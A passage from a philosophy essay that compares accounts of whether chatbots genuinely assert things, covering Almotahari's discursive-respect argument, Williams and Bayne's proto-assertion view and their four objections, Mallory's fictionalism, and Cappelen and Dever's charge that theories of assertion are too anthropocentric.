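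The second step depends on a claim about fairness. When two people cooperate and one respects the other's aims, the other ought to return that respect, because otherwise they benefit from their partner's efforts without doing their share. A woman who walks away from a man mid-sentence owes him an explanation or an apology, but she owes a chatbot nothing if she closes the browser tab while it is still replying. Almotahari concludes that the chatbot had no discursive respect for her, because if it had, she would have been obliged to return it.

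This inference is doubtful. Respecting someone's conversational goal means giving it proper weight, and a chatbot's goal, if it has one, is presumably to help the user. If she closes the tab because she has learned what she wanted to know, she hasn't frustrated that goal. The man may mind being left in mid-sentence because he wanted to finish, or because it hurts to be ignored. We can't assume that a considerate chatbot would mind for those reasons.

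Almotahari also accepts that an adult may have discursive respect for a toddler without the toddler owing it in return, because the adult is better able to keep the conversation going. One might likewise say that a user owes no such respect to a chatbot that is helping her and is much better informed than she is. Almotahari can reply that the user, unlike a toddler, is able to be considerate. But that restores the obligation only if she could treat the chatbot unfairly, which is the question at issue.

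Almotahari suggests that we owe discursive respect only to those whom disrespect can harm, for example by making them feel small. This is plausible as a claim about whom we can wrong, but less plausible as a condition on being considerate. Someone whom no rudeness could hurt might still take great care to tell others what they need to know. Almotahari's argument is therefore much like Butlin and Viebahn's. Both rule out assertion by models on the grounds that nothing is bad for them, and neither fully explains why a speaker who can't be harmed couldn't assert.

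The conclusion is also narrower than it sounds, because Almotahari uses "assertion" as a technical term for a particular way of transmitting knowledge. Almotahari allows that very young children assert things only in a looser, everyday sense. Like the chatbot's output, the three-year-old's remark about the bridge is therefore not an assertion in the technical sense, even though she can feel small.

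Almotahari also doubts whether language models understand English. Following Michael Dummett, he compares the concept of truth to the concept of winning at chess. A player who has the concept of winning knows how to choose moves in order to win, and a speaker who has the concept of truth knows how to avoid false assertions. Almotahari argues that models lack this knowledge because they lack discursive respect. But a con artist who doesn't care about his victims still knows which of his sentences are true. Almotahari could answer that the con artist is at least capable of respect, but it is hard to see why the con artist would need that capacity to tell truth from falsehood.

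### Four objections and a middle category

Williams and Bayne think there is a serious case that chatbots assert things. Chatbots switch between informing, asking, warning and storytelling, and people object to a falsehood in a factual answer but not in a story. Chatbots also defend, explain and withdraw their claims much as people do. But they find four serious objections, each holding that chatbots lack a feature that assertion requires, and reply to each that chatbots have the feature to some degree.

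| Objection | What chatbots supposedly lack | Williams and Bayne's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | A grasp of what words mean, since text alone gives no contact with things | Blind people partly understand "red", and many newer systems also process images and sound |
| Attitudes | Beliefs and intentions | Some internal states work partly like beliefs, and others partly like intentions |
| Mindreading | The ability to think about what a listener believes | A limited form of assertion may need only some sensitivity to what the audience knows and needs |
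| Norms | The right relation to the rules of assertion | Chatbots mostly follow the rules, and some respond to correction |

The evidence on intentions comes from Eric Todd and colleagues, who reported in 2023 that models contain compact representations of tasks, such as giving a word's opposite. Researchers could make a model start or stop doing a task by altering these representations. Such a representation resembles an intention in that it guides what the system does but, like the plan to end a line with "rabbit", it isn't about anyone's beliefs.

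Williams and Bayne conclude that chatbots may be making proto-assertions, like the toddler who answers "Zoo!" Chatbots probably have a better grasp of many words and of the norms of assertion than toddlers do, but Williams and Bayne still find it plausible that toddlers are closer to asserting fully. They would not call the thermometer with a feedback button a proto-asserter, because it lacks nearly all the other features.

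This position avoids drawing a sharp line through a child's development, but it works only if no single feature is essential to assertion. If a speaker must have interests to assert anything, as Butlin and Viebahn hold, a system with every other feature but no interests doesn't even partly assert. Williams and Bayne treat failing the third condition as just one more missing feature, but they don't show that the condition is inessential. The comparison with learning to walk also fits children better than chatbots, because a wind-up toy can take unsteady steps without learning to walk.

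Fictionalism is their main rival for the middle ground, apart from the proxy view. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, argues that a chatbot's outputs are literally meaningless but have a meaning within a game of make-believe that users play. Users can still learn about the world through the game, because it helps them use the chatbot as they would a scientific instrument. On this view, a traveller who asks about the bridge pretends that someone is answering her, and can learn from the reply that the bridge is closed.

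Williams and Bayne object that Mallory sees no deep difference between a chatbot and a calculator, except that the chatbot is a better prop for the game. They think chatbots are closer to human speakers in substance as well as appearance. That greater similarity doesn't refute fictionalism, since a flight simulator is much more like an aeroplane than a cardboard box is, but neither flies. To show that a chatbot is closer to *asserting*, and not just a more elaborate prop, Williams and Bayne have to rely on their answers to the four objections.

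### Whether the theories are too human

Cappelen and Dever suspect that the problem is with existing theories of assertion. They expect these theories to seem "parochial" and "too anthropocentric" to anyone who applies them to machines. They propose removing the features that belong only to human communication and seeing what remains. They predict that this would produce a notion of assertion that fits machines and also improve theories of human assertion.

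They illustrate the problem with SmartCredit, an imaginary neural network that gives a woman called Lucie a credit score of 550. Her bank then refuses her a mortgage. Even if the output means that Lucie is a high risk, we can still ask whether SmartCredit takes a stand on this or only represents it. Some philosophers, such as Peter Hanks, think that ascribing a property to something already commits one to its having that property, so there is no further question. But Hanks then has to explain "if" clauses, in which a speaker can describe a bridge as closed without claiming that it is.

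Cappelen and Dever don't develop the revised theory. Cappelen doubts that assertion is a useful category, and Dever sympathises with Hanks. They suggest that anyone who does develop it should look for the notion of assertion that would give audiences the most knowledge, and they think this makes the rule "assert only what you know" attractive. But a reliable thermometer also gives people knowledge, so this criterion needs something more to separate assertions from signals.

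Williams and Bayne reply that a revised theory would have to be better than its rivals by some agreed standard, not just more inclusive of machines. One such standard is whether a theory counts young children's remarks as assertions, as we have reason to do whatever we think about chatbots. By this standard, Grice's requirement of nested intentions does look parochial, since it fits the speech of reflective adults better than that of three-year-olds. The requirement that speakers be answerable for what they say looks less parochial, because even a two-year-old accepts correction when she calls a rhinoceros a dinosaur. If we dropped this requirement altogether, little would separate the driver's claim that the bridge is closed from the road sign's display of the same words.
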